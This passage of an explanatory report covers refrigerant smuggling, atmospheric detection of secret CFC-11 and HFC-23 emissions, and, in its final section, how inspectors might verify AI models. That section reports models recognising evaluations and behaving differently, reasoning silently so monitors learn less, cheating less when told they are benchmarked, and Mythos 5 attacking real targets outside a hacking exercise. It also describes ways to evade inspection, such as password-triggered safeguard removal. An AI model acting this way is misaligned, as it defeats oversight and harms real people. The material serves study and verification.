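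That is hard to reconcile with UNEP's *Compilation of information provided by parties on illegal trade practices* (2024), which mentions iPIC in only one of 713 cases. Officials competing for an award had some reason to count generously. But a government that refuses a shipment in advance has nothing to seize, so it may never report a case.

Of the 713 cases that governments reported, 494 began with a customs check of documents or cargo, and about half of those involved random checks. Informants and intelligence from other agencies led to 14 cases, and comparisons of trade data led to only five.

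Customs services have also run joint operations. In the first, Sky-Hole Patching, 21 countries seized 796 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances between 2006 and 2009. Even if they had seized it all in one year, it would have been less than 6 per cent of the 14,000 tonnes of CFCs that smugglers were thought to be taking into developing countries each year.

Few governments punished smugglers as severely as the US did. UNEP counts criminal charges in 29 of the 713 cases and imprisonment in four. The fines it cites range from $25 to $40,000. The largest was for 22.9 tonnes of HCFC-22, or about $1.75 a kilogram.

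### Paying factories to close

China agreed to close its CFC factories by 2007, three years earlier than planned, in return for money from the Multilateral Fund, which richer members of the treaty finance to help developing countries comply. The agency's investigators visited China in 2005, while the closures were under way. A trader whose export licence had expired offered them CFC-12 in HFC-134a packaging and said his company had done this many times. Licensing had not stopped him, but he could not continue for long without a factory to supply him.

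Closing a CFC factory cuts off buyers in every country, whereas tighter enforcement in one market can send the gas to another. The dates offer some support for the idea that closures were the main reason smuggling fell in developing countries. A freeze on CFC use in 1999 was enough to start smuggling there. The treaty then required cuts of 50 per cent in 2005, 85 per cent in 2007 and 100 per cent in 2010, which should have made smuggling much more profitable. But there is no record of a comparable surge in CFC smuggling after 2007, and the simplest explanation is that there was little new gas left to smuggle.

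This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Tracing suspicious shipments of ozone-depleting substances* gives a 2012 estimate of up to 12,000 tonnes of illegal trade in Asia and the Pacific, but does not give the CFC share. HCFCs probably made up most of the trade by then. The closures also did not last everywhere, since scientists later detected new production of CFC-11.

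### Why smuggling returned

Smugglers moved on to HCFCs as governments restricted them. In 2008 UNEP estimated that up to ten ships a day were carrying small illegal loads into southern Europe. Two years later the US acted against a company that had illegally imported 418 tonnes of HCFC-22 and another that had traded 101 tonnes on the black market. So the earlier convictions had not deterred everyone from smuggling the next gas. The trade continues in countries that still use HCFCs. In *Cold play*, Ngwenya (2026) describes buying a cylinder of HCFC-22 for cash from an unregistered dealer in Durban.

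With HFCs, the EU recreated the conditions that had made CFC smuggling profitable. It began to cut supply through quotas in 2015, before the treaty covered HFCs. Companies had built up large stocks in 2014, which delayed the shortage. Prices then rose sharply as a 37 per cent cut in supply, due in 2018, approached, and they peaked at 6 to 13 times their 2015 level. Meanwhile, Chinese factories could still make HFCs cheaply and legally.

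The EU could not respond as it had with CFCs. It was reducing the use of HFCs rather than ending it, so much of the gas on sale was still legal. The EU did ban disposable cylinders, which gives inspectors something visible to look for. But smugglers can use refillable cylinders instead, just as smugglers in Nepal moved CFCs into the larger cylinders common in India.

The quota also made some gases especially attractive to smuggle, because the EU counts HFCs by their warming effect. A kilogram of R404A counts as 3.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In mid-2025 the quota added €62 to the price of that kilogram, or about €16 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A smuggler would have saved only about €6 a kilogram on a gas with a tenth of the warming effect. This probably explains why R404A made up 35 per cent of the refrigerant seizures that the Environmental Investigation Agency recorded worldwide in 2020.

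Many importers declared HFCs at customs without having a quota for them. The agency compared EU customs data with the quota for 2018 and found that total imports were too high to be legal. Other importers brought cylinders in by van or passenger coach, and traders told undercover investigators that they routinely bribed border officials. When Poland and Bulgaria tightened their checks, Romania became an important entry route. Authorities across the EU seized more than 918 tonnes of HFCs between 2018 and 2020.

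Organised criminals also joined the trade. In Operation Marum in 2022, Spanish authorities, Europol and the EU's anti-fraud office arrested 27 people and seized 111 tonnes of refrigerants worth €11 million. The network was also involved in narcotics and laundered its profits through a Madrid travel agency and expensive cars. Some of the HFCs had arrived in Valencia with papers listing Jordan as their destination but were sold in Spain.

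The US tried to stop a black market before it formed by creating a task force in 2021, just before its own HFC limits began. In its first year, the task force blocked HFC imports equivalent to almost 900,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The EPA also cancelled import allowances worth more than five million tonnes because it suspected their holders of breaking licensing or reporting rules. Cancelling an allowance is quicker than a criminal trial and reduces a company's future sales, but it does not affect smugglers who never had an allowance.

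The EPA planned to use scannable codes to track each container of HFCs from the importer to the final sale. A federal appeals court struck down that rule in June 2023 because Congress had not given the agency the power to make it.

### The European black market in 2026

Smugglers now advertise openly online. Journalismfund Europe's *The Online Market for Super-Pollutant Gases* describes how reporters spent two months posing as buyers in the UK, Romania and Italy. They contacted 65 companies on the trading sites Alibaba and Made-in-China, and about 80 per cent of those that replied were willing to sell them banned disposable cylinders. These were only offers, so some sellers may have been unable to get the gas through customs.

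Other gas did get through. In the small Italian town of Pagani, the reporters found a shop with hundreds of refillable HFC cylinders from Algeria, a route nobody had reported before. Romanian court records describe smugglers using established cigarette routes and abusing transit rules, much as the Florida smugglers had. In the UK, which has its own quota system, customs officers cannot see in real time how much quota an importer has left. The UK imposed £4.4 million in civil penalties over seven years, but some companies reoffended.

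An online marketplace might be easier to police than its thousands of sellers, because a large platform has far more to lose than an anonymous seller who can open a new account. In July 2026 the EU fined Alibaba's AliExpress €550 million over illegal and counterfeit goods, though the case was not about refrigerants (Euronews, *EU slaps €550 million fine on AliExpress over illegal and counterfeit goods*, 2026).

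Customs officers are still making large seizures. AlphaTV's *ΑΑΔΕ* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 Greek officials searched a lorry with Turkish plates and found 1,000 cylinders of R404A under a load of plasterboard. They valued the cargo at €884,400, or about €884 a cylinder. DW found smuggled cylinders selling online for €180 to €250, so official valuations may greatly overstate what smugglers lose. In November, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Illegaler Handel* (2026), German authorities announced the seizure of 14 tonnes in one district near Stuttgart.

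Estimates of the total are much less certain. *European HFC phase-out remains on track* (Everitt, 2026) puts illegal HFCs at 20 to 40 per cent of the legitimate EU market, without saying who produced the estimate. Stuttgarter Nachrichten attributes more than 40 per cent of all fluorinated gases traded in the EU to the black market.

These percentages have different bases. Illegal sales equal to 40 per cent of the legal market are about 29 per cent of all sales, because the total includes the illegal gas. To supply 40 per cent of all sales, the black market would have to be two-thirds the size of the legal one. The higher figure may be Everitt's upper limit mistakenly given as a share of all sales. Everitt's range is equivalent to about 17 to 29 per cent of all sales.

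As with CFCs, companies that sell the legal product have an interest in high estimates of the illegal trade. Batiactu's *Climatisations, Pac : des professionnels déplorent l'essor des gaz fluorés illégaux* (2026) reports that in September 2026 people in the French industry warned of growing illegal sales. But the state government behind the Hessen survey of repair shops had no such commercial interest, and its figure of about a quarter falls within Everitt's range. That survey covers only one gas in one trade, however, and is seven years old.

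Authorities seize only a small fraction of the estimated illegal trade. The EU's legal supply of fluorinated gases for cooling and heat pumps was 47,394 tonnes in 2025. If the 20 to 40 per cent range applied to all of it, the black market would amount to roughly 9,500 to 19,000 tonnes a year. Italy, which has probably confiscated more HFCs than any other country, has seized just over 800 tonnes since 2019.

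The quotas have still reduced the use of these gases. Everitt reports that the EU's legal supply of fluorinated gases in 2025 was 53 per cent below its 2015 level, measured by warming effect. Adding illegal gas equal to 20 to 40 per cent of that supply would shrink the reduction to between 34 and 44 per cent. This assumes that smuggling was negligible in 2015 and that a tonne of illegal gas warms the climate as much as a tonne of legal gas. If smugglers still favour R404A, the real reduction is smaller.

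## How did the atmosphere reveal secret production of CFC-11?

Estimates of CFC smuggling rest on seizures, sales figures and unexplained numbers. Secret production leaves better evidence because some of the gas escapes into the air, where scientists can measure it. This method, called top-down monitoring, estimates the total amount of an activity from its traces in a shared medium, without relying on what anyone reports. In 2018, eight years after the worldwide ban, it led scientists to conclude that someone was making CFC-11 again.

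Manufacturers had used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam, where it fills the bubbles. Most of the gas stays in the foam for decades and leaks out slowly, so emissions would continue long after production ended. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) uses a figure of 1.42 million tonnes for the stock that remained in foam and old equipment in 2008. Governments had reported almost no new production since 2006, so emissions should have shrunk as that stock ran down.

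### The global balance

The amount of CFC-11 in the air depends on how much people release and how much sunlight destroys:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed that year.

Instruments measure the change in the amount of CFC-11 in the air. The amount destroyed each year is the amount in the air divided by the gas's average lifetime in years. *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*, by Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues, gives a lifetime of 52 years and a global average in 2018 of 231 to 234 molecules of CFC-11 per trillion molecules of air (parts per trillion, or ppt).

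At 233 ppt, sunlight destroys 233 / 52, or about 4.5 ppt a year. If nobody had released any CFC-11, the concentration would have fallen by that much. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 it fell by only 1.0 ppt a year, so emissions must have replaced the rest:

−1.0 + 4.5 = 3.5 ppt a year.

From 2002 to 2012 the concentration had fallen faster, by 2.1 ppt, or 0.85 per cent, a year. These figures imply an average concentration of about 247 ppt over the decade, of which about 4.8 ppt was destroyed each year. Emissions were therefore about 2.7 ppt a year. In the later period they were roughly 30 per cent higher.

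The lifetime of CFC-11 in the atmosphere is uncertain, with a likely range of 43 to 67 years. A lifetime of 43 years gives emissions of 4.4 ppt a year in the later period, and a lifetime of 67 years gives 2.5 ppt, but the increase between the two periods is 0.8 to 0.9 ppt a year in both cases. Scientists could therefore be confident that emissions had risen without knowing their exact size.

Montzka and colleagues used a fuller model that treats the two hemispheres and the stratosphere separately. They found that emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about 25 per cent.

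Faulty instruments or weather could also have explained the slower decline in CFC-11. Faulty instruments were unlikely, because three measurement systems at NOAA found the same slowdown and other long-lived gases did not show it. Weather was harder to rule out. In some years winds carry less CFC-11 up to the stratosphere, so sunlight destroys less of it. When the team ran climate models with the winds of those years and held emissions constant after 2012, CFC-11 fell faster than it had in reality. Weather therefore could not explain the whole slowdown, though it might explain up to half of the apparent rise in emissions.

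Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so the north always has slightly more than the south. After 2012 that difference grew by half, and none of the simulations with constant emissions reproduced the increase.

Old foam could have caused the rise only if the yearly leak had doubled within a decade, from 3.5 to 7 per cent of the stock, according to NOAA's factsheet *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). Demolishing old buildings releases some gas, but these emissions should grow slowly and appear first in rich countries, and American emissions were falling. Unreported production was the most plausible explanation left.

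### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The first clue to the source's location, which a global balance cannot show, came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. Autumn winds there bring polluted air from eastern Asia. For years, the levels of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, an industrial solvent, had risen and fallen together in that air. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them, which suggested that the new emissions also came from eastern Asia.

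Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to locate the source precisely. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Air that has recently passed over a source reaches these stations with more CFC-11 than air from the open ocean, which contains only the background level.

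Scientists run a weather model backwards to find out where a sample of air has been. For samples from Taiwan, Adcock and colleagues released 30,000 imaginary particles at the sampling point and followed them back for 12 days. The resulting map, called a footprint, shows where many particles had passed within 100 metres of the ground. Emissions from those places would have strongly affected the sample.

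The next step is inverse modelling, which works out the emissions from the measurements. For each sample,

excess over background = s₁ × e₁ + s₂ × e₂ + …

where e is the emissions of each area and s, taken from the footprint, is how strongly that area affects the sample. Suppose air that has crossed only Shandong, a province in north-eastern China, has an excess of 4 ppt. Air that has spent the same time over Shandong and then crossed South Korea has an excess of 6 ppt. Shandong accounts for 4 ppt and South Korea for the other 2. In practice there are many more areas, and both the measurements and the winds contain errors, so the software looks for the map of emissions that best fits the whole record.

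Rigby and colleagues found that eastern mainland China emitted 13,400 ± 1,700 tonnes of CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017, which was 7,000 ± 3,000 more than in 2008–2012. This increase, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The range seems to come from two estimates of the global rise, 17,000 and 11,000 tonnes, since 7,000 is 41 per cent of the first and 64 per cent of the second.

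The team found no significant increase in the other regions it could check, but many regions had no suitable monitoring station, so perhaps half of the new emissions had no known origin. Even in China, the team could trace emissions only to provinces, not to factories.

The Taiwanese samples provided a partial check. Adcock and colleagues collected 135 of them in the springs of 2014 to 2018, and CFC-11 levels were most closely associated with air from eastern China. They then compared CFC-11 with other gases in the same air whose emissions had already been estimated. If a plume contains one molecule of CFC-11 for every ten of another gas, the estimate for CFC-11 is a tenth of that gas's emissions, counted in molecules.

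This method put Chinese emissions at 19,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, 7,000 ± 5,000 more than in 2008–2011. The increase matches the earlier result, although the margin of error is wide. The check was not fully independent, because the emission estimates for two of the comparison gases relied on measurements from Gosan.

### The foam makers

Investigators found companies using CFC-11 well before modellers traced the emissions to particular provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency sent people to China immediately after the 2018 paper appeared. Of the 21 foam companies they interviewed, 18 admitted using CFC-11. The agency did not pick these companies at random, so the proportion cannot be generalised to the whole industry. But the admissions are direct evidence of new use, which researchers could infer from the global balance only by ruling out other explanations. According to the agency's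 *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, the foam industry was concentrated in the same areas that Rigby and colleagues later identified.

The likely motive was cost. Adcock and colleagues report a suggestion that HCFC-141b, a legal gas for making foam, had become harder to get while demand for building insulation was growing, though they describe this as speculation. If it is right, restricting HCFC-141b had made CFC-11 the cheaper option again.

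Much more CFC-11 was produced than escaped, because most of the gas stayed in the foam. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimates secret production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how much gas escapes during manufacture. The upper half is harder to believe because reported production in all developing countries combined had peaked at less than 50,000 tonnes a year in the late 1990s.

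Even the low estimate of 25,000 tonnes a year is more than the roughly 20,000 tonnes of all ozone-depleting substances that smugglers probably moved in the mid-1990s. It is also about five times the total weight of such substances in the Environmental Investigation Agency's record of seizures over two decades. Secret production was between 7 and 29 per cent of the 1980s peak of about 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year.

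The agency's estimate of the quantity looks too high. It calculated that foam made with illegal CFC-11 in China between 2013 and 2017 held the equivalent of almost four billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly 800,000 tonnes of CFC-11 at the conversion rate in the same statement. Montzka and colleagues estimated the addition to the global stock at 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes by the start of 2020.

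### The crackdown and the delay

China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019. A press release on idw, a German science news service, says the authorities reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production plants. The authorities found only small amounts of banned gas compared with what the air measurements implied. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) shows that emissions nevertheless fell sharply.

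| Period | World emissions, thousand tonnes a year | Eastern China, thousand tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world: to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

By late 2019 and early 2020 the concentration of CFC-11 was falling by 1.0 per cent a year, faster than at any time since measurements began in the 1970s. Emissions had dropped before the pandemic started, so it was not the cause. The decline in China also seems to have lasted. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports falling emissions of CFC-12, which factories usually make together with CFC-11.

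Some producers may have stopped before the first paper appeared in May 2018. Emissions of CFC-12 and of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, suggest that production in eastern China was already declining during 2017 and 2018. The exposure may therefore not explain the whole improvement, although Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* describes a direct sequence from the 2018 study to the investigations and the crackdown.

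Eastern China also accounted for only 60 ± 30 per cent of the global fall in emissions, and nobody has identified where the rest occurred. Producers elsewhere may have stopped because they knew that scientists and governments were looking, but no direct evidence supports this.

Emissions began to rise in 2013, and production probably started at least a year earlier. Montzka was presenting the uneven decline at conferences in 2016, when weather was still a possible explanation. The journal received the paper in November 2017 and published it in May 2018, about five years after the rise began. Finding the provinces took until 2019. Emissions returned to their earlier level that year, but the papers confirming this did not appear until February 2021.

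So detection took five or six years, while the fall in emissions after publication took little more than one. Much of the delay came from the need to be sure the rise was real, because unusual winds can distort estimates of global emissions for three to five years. Stations close to the source can detect a plume within days, and those in South Korea and Japan were already running when emissions rose, so a routine regional analysis might have revealed the increase sooner.

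The delay did limited damage to the ozone layer. Montzka and colleagues calculate that the episode will eventually add less than 60 ppt of chlorine to the atmosphere, under 2.5 per cent of the total. If production had kept emissions at their 2002–2016 average, it would have added about 300 ppt by 2100. CFCs damage the ozone layer slowly, so governments have time to correct a violation they discover late.

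### Why the method worked

CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so NOAA could estimate world emissions from 12 remote sites without knowing where the gas came from, and a producer could not keep the escaping gas inside its own country.

CFC-11 also persists, so gas that escapes on a day when nobody is sampling will still be in the air the following year, and gaps in the record matter little. But persistence also makes new emissions harder to detect, because they mix with a large amount of old gas. The extra 0.8 ppt a year was less than 0.4 per cent of the CFC-11 already in the air, and scientists noticed it only because they could measure the global average to within 0.1 to 0.2 ppt.

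No other source of CFC-11 varied enough to hide the emissions from new production. Old foam was releasing about four times as much CFC-11 as the increase that Montzka and colleagues detected, but its emissions change slowly and predictably. If they had varied by 20,000 tonnes from year to year, the new production could have gone unnoticed. A modest illegal source of methyl bromide, a fumigant that the treaty also controls, would be harder to distinguish because the oceans release the gas naturally, the treaty still allows some uses, and it lasts less than a year in the air.

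Finally, the measurements did not depend on the violator's cooperation, unlike the production figures that governments report under the treaty. The factories in Shandong and Hebei had no control over a station in South Korea. Scientists could detect the emissions without China admitting inspectors or handing over documents, although China had to act to stop them.

### HFC-23 and the missing stations

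Detection has not solved the problem of HFC-23 emissions. The gas is a by-product of making HCFC-22, and the Kigali Amendment requires factories to destroy it as far as practicable. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, estimate from air measurements that 14,200 tonnes escaped in 2023. If factories destroyed as much as they reported, known sources would account for only 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes.

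For two decades before 2015, measured and reported emissions agreed closely. During part of that time, a United Nations carbon-credit scheme supported and verified much of the destruction in developing countries. A gap between measured and reported emissions opened in 2015, just as a few developing countries began reporting much more destruction. Factories may have destroyed less than they claimed. The panel also considers it possible that there is an unknown or underestimated source, and regards the cause as unresolved.

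Regional measurements account for only 43 per cent of the world's HFC-23 emissions. Eastern China released about 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while China reported 900 tonnes for the entire country. Nobody has used air measurements to estimate recent emissions from Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States.

Those five countries are unlikely to explain the rest if their reports are roughly right. Together they report about 7 per cent of the HFC-23 that factories generate, or some 1,700 tonnes. About 8,100 tonnes of emissions have no known location, so more than 6,000 would remain unexplained even if the five had destroyed none of theirs. The remainder could come from parts of China beyond the range of the stations, from by-product gas that factories never report, or from an unrecognised source.

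By 2023 the gap had lasted eight years and had narrowed only from about 15,000 tonnes to 12,000. This may be partly because the factories are legal. Any plant making CFC-11 for foam was breaking the rules, so inspectors only had to find it, but at an HCFC-22 plant they have to establish whether the equipment that destroys the by-product ran all year. The treaty's members have since invited the relevant countries to report their 2025 figures and examine their own emissions, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The figures will help only if they are accurate, which the air measurements give reason to doubt. In September 2026 the treaty's technical panel, TEAP, returned to the problem in its *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026).

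More stations would make secret production easier to locate, but in September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ground network tracking the ozone layer's recovery was shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Stations that measure ozone do not necessarily measure CFCs, so the warning does not prove that the ability to detect secret production has declined.

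That ability depends on a few funders. NOAA runs one of the two global networks that tracked CFC-11, and NASA has long supported the other, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment. US budget cuts could therefore weaken the monitoring of a treaty that binds every country. IISD reports that delegates at a working group in 2026 discussed both monitoring and the treaty's finances, but the funding talks concerned the Multilateral Fund, not the measuring stations.

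## Can an inspector tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one?

An inspector who finds a suspicious refrigerant cylinder can test it on the spot. A handheld identifier draws in a little gas, shines infrared light through it and measures which wavelengths the gas absorbs. Each refrigerant absorbs a different set, so the device shows what the cylinder holds within minutes.

Honest buyers needed such tests as much as customs officers did. Around 2000, dealers in Malaysia labelled $40 cylinders of CFC-12 as HFC-134a and sold them for $90, so customers who paid extra for the safe product got the banned one. In 2003 Philippine customs officers seized 454 cylinders with the same false label. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the cylinders contained a mixture of CFC-12, HCFC-22, HFC-134a and a hydrocarbon.

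The fraud continues with newer gases. In June 2026, Gray's *HVAC Industry Warns of Counterfeit Refrigerants Entering U.S. Supply Chain* reported that American suppliers were warning of counterfeits in packaging that imitated trusted brands. The counterfeits were labeled as A2L refrigerants, a class of mildly flammable gases that are replacing older HFCs.

An identifier cannot settle whether a gas is new or recycled, or whether a quota covers it. For that, officers need documents.

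An AI inspector would have more to establish: whether a model is the certified one, whether an online service is really running it, and whether the certified model is safe.

### Is this the certified model, unaltered?

Suppose a hospital runs a model on its own computers. The simplest check is to compare the hash of the hospital's model file with the hash of the certified one. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Identical files always give the same hash, and with a modern formula nobody knows how to make a different file that matches. If the two hashes match, the hospital's file is an exact copy.

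Changing just one of a model's billions of parameters produces a completely different hash. A regulator could therefore use hashes to list approved models but not banned ones, because anyone distributing a model stripped of its safeguards could avoid a match by slightly altering one parameter. An inspector who finds that a model's hash doesn't match an approved one also cannot tell from the hash what changed. Someone may have removed the safeguards, or only compressed the model by storing each parameter with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run.

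The hospital could also keep the certified file on disk and run a different one. A fingerprint avoids this problem by identifying a model from its answers. The inspector sends a set of questions and compares the replies with those of known models. A match shows that the model behaves like the certified one, which is weaker evidence than a matching hash.

Small changes to a model's weights may barely change its fingerprint. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to tell original models from compressed copies, and accuracy was between 48 and 52 per cent, no better than chance. The same kind of classifier had been about 98 per cent accurate at telling different models apart, and about 80 per cent accurate at telling larger from smaller models in one family.

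A stripped model should be easier to catch, since it complies with requests that the certified model refuses, and an inspector could make some of those requests. But an operator who expected the visit could put a filter in front of the model for the day, or train the model to drop its safeguards only when a user enters a password.

Attested hardware offers stronger proof. A protected part of the chip records which software the chip loads, and that software can compute the hash of the weights. The chip then signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and the inspector checks the signature. This shows that the certified file was running on that machine, and any change to the weights would change the hash. The record can also cover the filters around the model, which a hash of the weights alone would miss.

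In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose using such hardware to confirm that a developer deploys the same model that evaluators tested. They warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Anyone who extracted the secret key could forge the signature. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also expect that states could bypass chip-based checks until researchers solve several technical problems.

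Most hospitals and banks have neither the skill nor the motive to break into a chip, so weaker hardware might be good enough for a domestic mandate. It would do little about private laptops, whose owners can run a downloaded model without any attestation.

### Is the hosted service running the model it advertises?

A customer of a hosted service sees only the text that comes back. The provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, much as the Malaysian dealers filled HFC-134a cylinders with CFC-12.

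Some resellers appear to sell one model under another's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 access points to "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. Some answers sold as coming from OpenAI's GPT-5 had fingerprints resembling those of the Chinese models GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. These results can't be applied to established cloud companies, because the services tested were unofficial resellers. A failed fingerprint check is also weaker proof than a chemical test for CFCs.

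A provider is harder to catch if it replaces the advertised model for only some answers. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes an audit for this. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to measure how improbable each of the service's answers is. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all the answers somewhat more or less probable, so the method adjusts for that shift. It then flags the service if too many answers are still very improbable.

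The company tested the method on 26 endpoints that it judged honest and on artificial mixtures of answers from different models. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in access fees. The table shows how often such an audit caught a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, under ordinary user settings.

| Model secretly used | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
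|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same model served by different companies, so a provider's settings can apparently determine whether the audit works. The experiment did not include stripped models. A stripped copy of the advertised model would probably write even more like the original than the previous release does, and so be at least as hard to detect from ordinary answers.

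False alarms matter too, because most services are presumably honest. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 services use the outside provider's previous release for a tenth of their answers. At the rates in the Qwen test above, inspectors would catch about 35 of the cheats and wrongly flag at most two honest services, since no honest endpoint was flagged in more than 0.2 per cent of audits. In the same test with Google's Gemma model, the audit caught every cheat, but the worst false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. If every honest service had that rate, inspectors would wrongly flag 66 of them. A flag is therefore enough to justify an investigation, but not a fine.

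Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could learn to recognise audit questions and use the genuine model only for those. Volkswagen similarly used software that cut its diesel cars' emissions during laboratory tests. Auditors can respond with questions that look like ordinary traffic. The *API-TAIL* method also requires the certified model's weights, so a regulator would have to obtain copies of closed models or have their developers run the comparison.

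### Is the certified model safe?

Even if a model exactly matches the certified file, the certification may have been wrong. Nobody can yet work out everything a model will do by reading its weights, so evaluators have to give it tasks and watch how it behaves.

Inspectors can try only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. If a model fails each independent test with probability p, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3 / n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, inspectors can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 300 times a day.

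That calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which is increasingly doubtful. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96 per cent of runs of one test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

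Inspectors are also learning less from reading a model's reasoning as models become able to do more of it without writing it down. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

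In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognised it was being tested, and that it did not always put this into words. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts these tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

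Evidence conflicts on whether AI systems behave better when they can tell they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. An inspector whose test was that easy to recognise would have underestimated the cheating almost fivefold. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the mention and 53 per cent with it. Peralice did this work in a couple of days with a single environment and calls it very tentative.

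Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI: all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted the results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. A model's test results may therefore depend more on its guess about what the examiner wants than on whether it suspects it is being tested.

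In *SayDo* (2026), a robot-safety benchmark, a model suspected that the "correct" behaviour in a simulated task was to refuse, then reasoned that the test probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured it.

Models may also behave badly because they think nothing is at stake, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI then replayed the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when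 asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

If regulators follow that advice, a test can justify refusing a certificate much more easily than granting one. A model may pass only because it recognised the test, whereas a failure shows that it is capable of the behaviour and sometimes inclined to it. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

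Chinese models pose the same difficulty. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

### Certifying the process instead

An inspector who visits a pharmacy cannot test whether a pill is safe either. Regulators approve the medicine on evidence from clinical trials, inspect the factory and require records for each batch, so the inspector only has to confirm that the box on the shelf came through that system. German officials do much the same when they ask a refrigerant dealer for proof of quota.

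A regulator could treat AI this way. Specialists would assess each model once, with access to its weights, training records and test logs, and field inspectors would check only a hash or an attestation. In one respect the method suits AI better than medicine, because copies of a file are identical, whereas a factory can spoil a batch of medicine. Specialists could also use evidence that no field test provides, such as the readings of internal activity behind Anthropic's 43 per cent figure.

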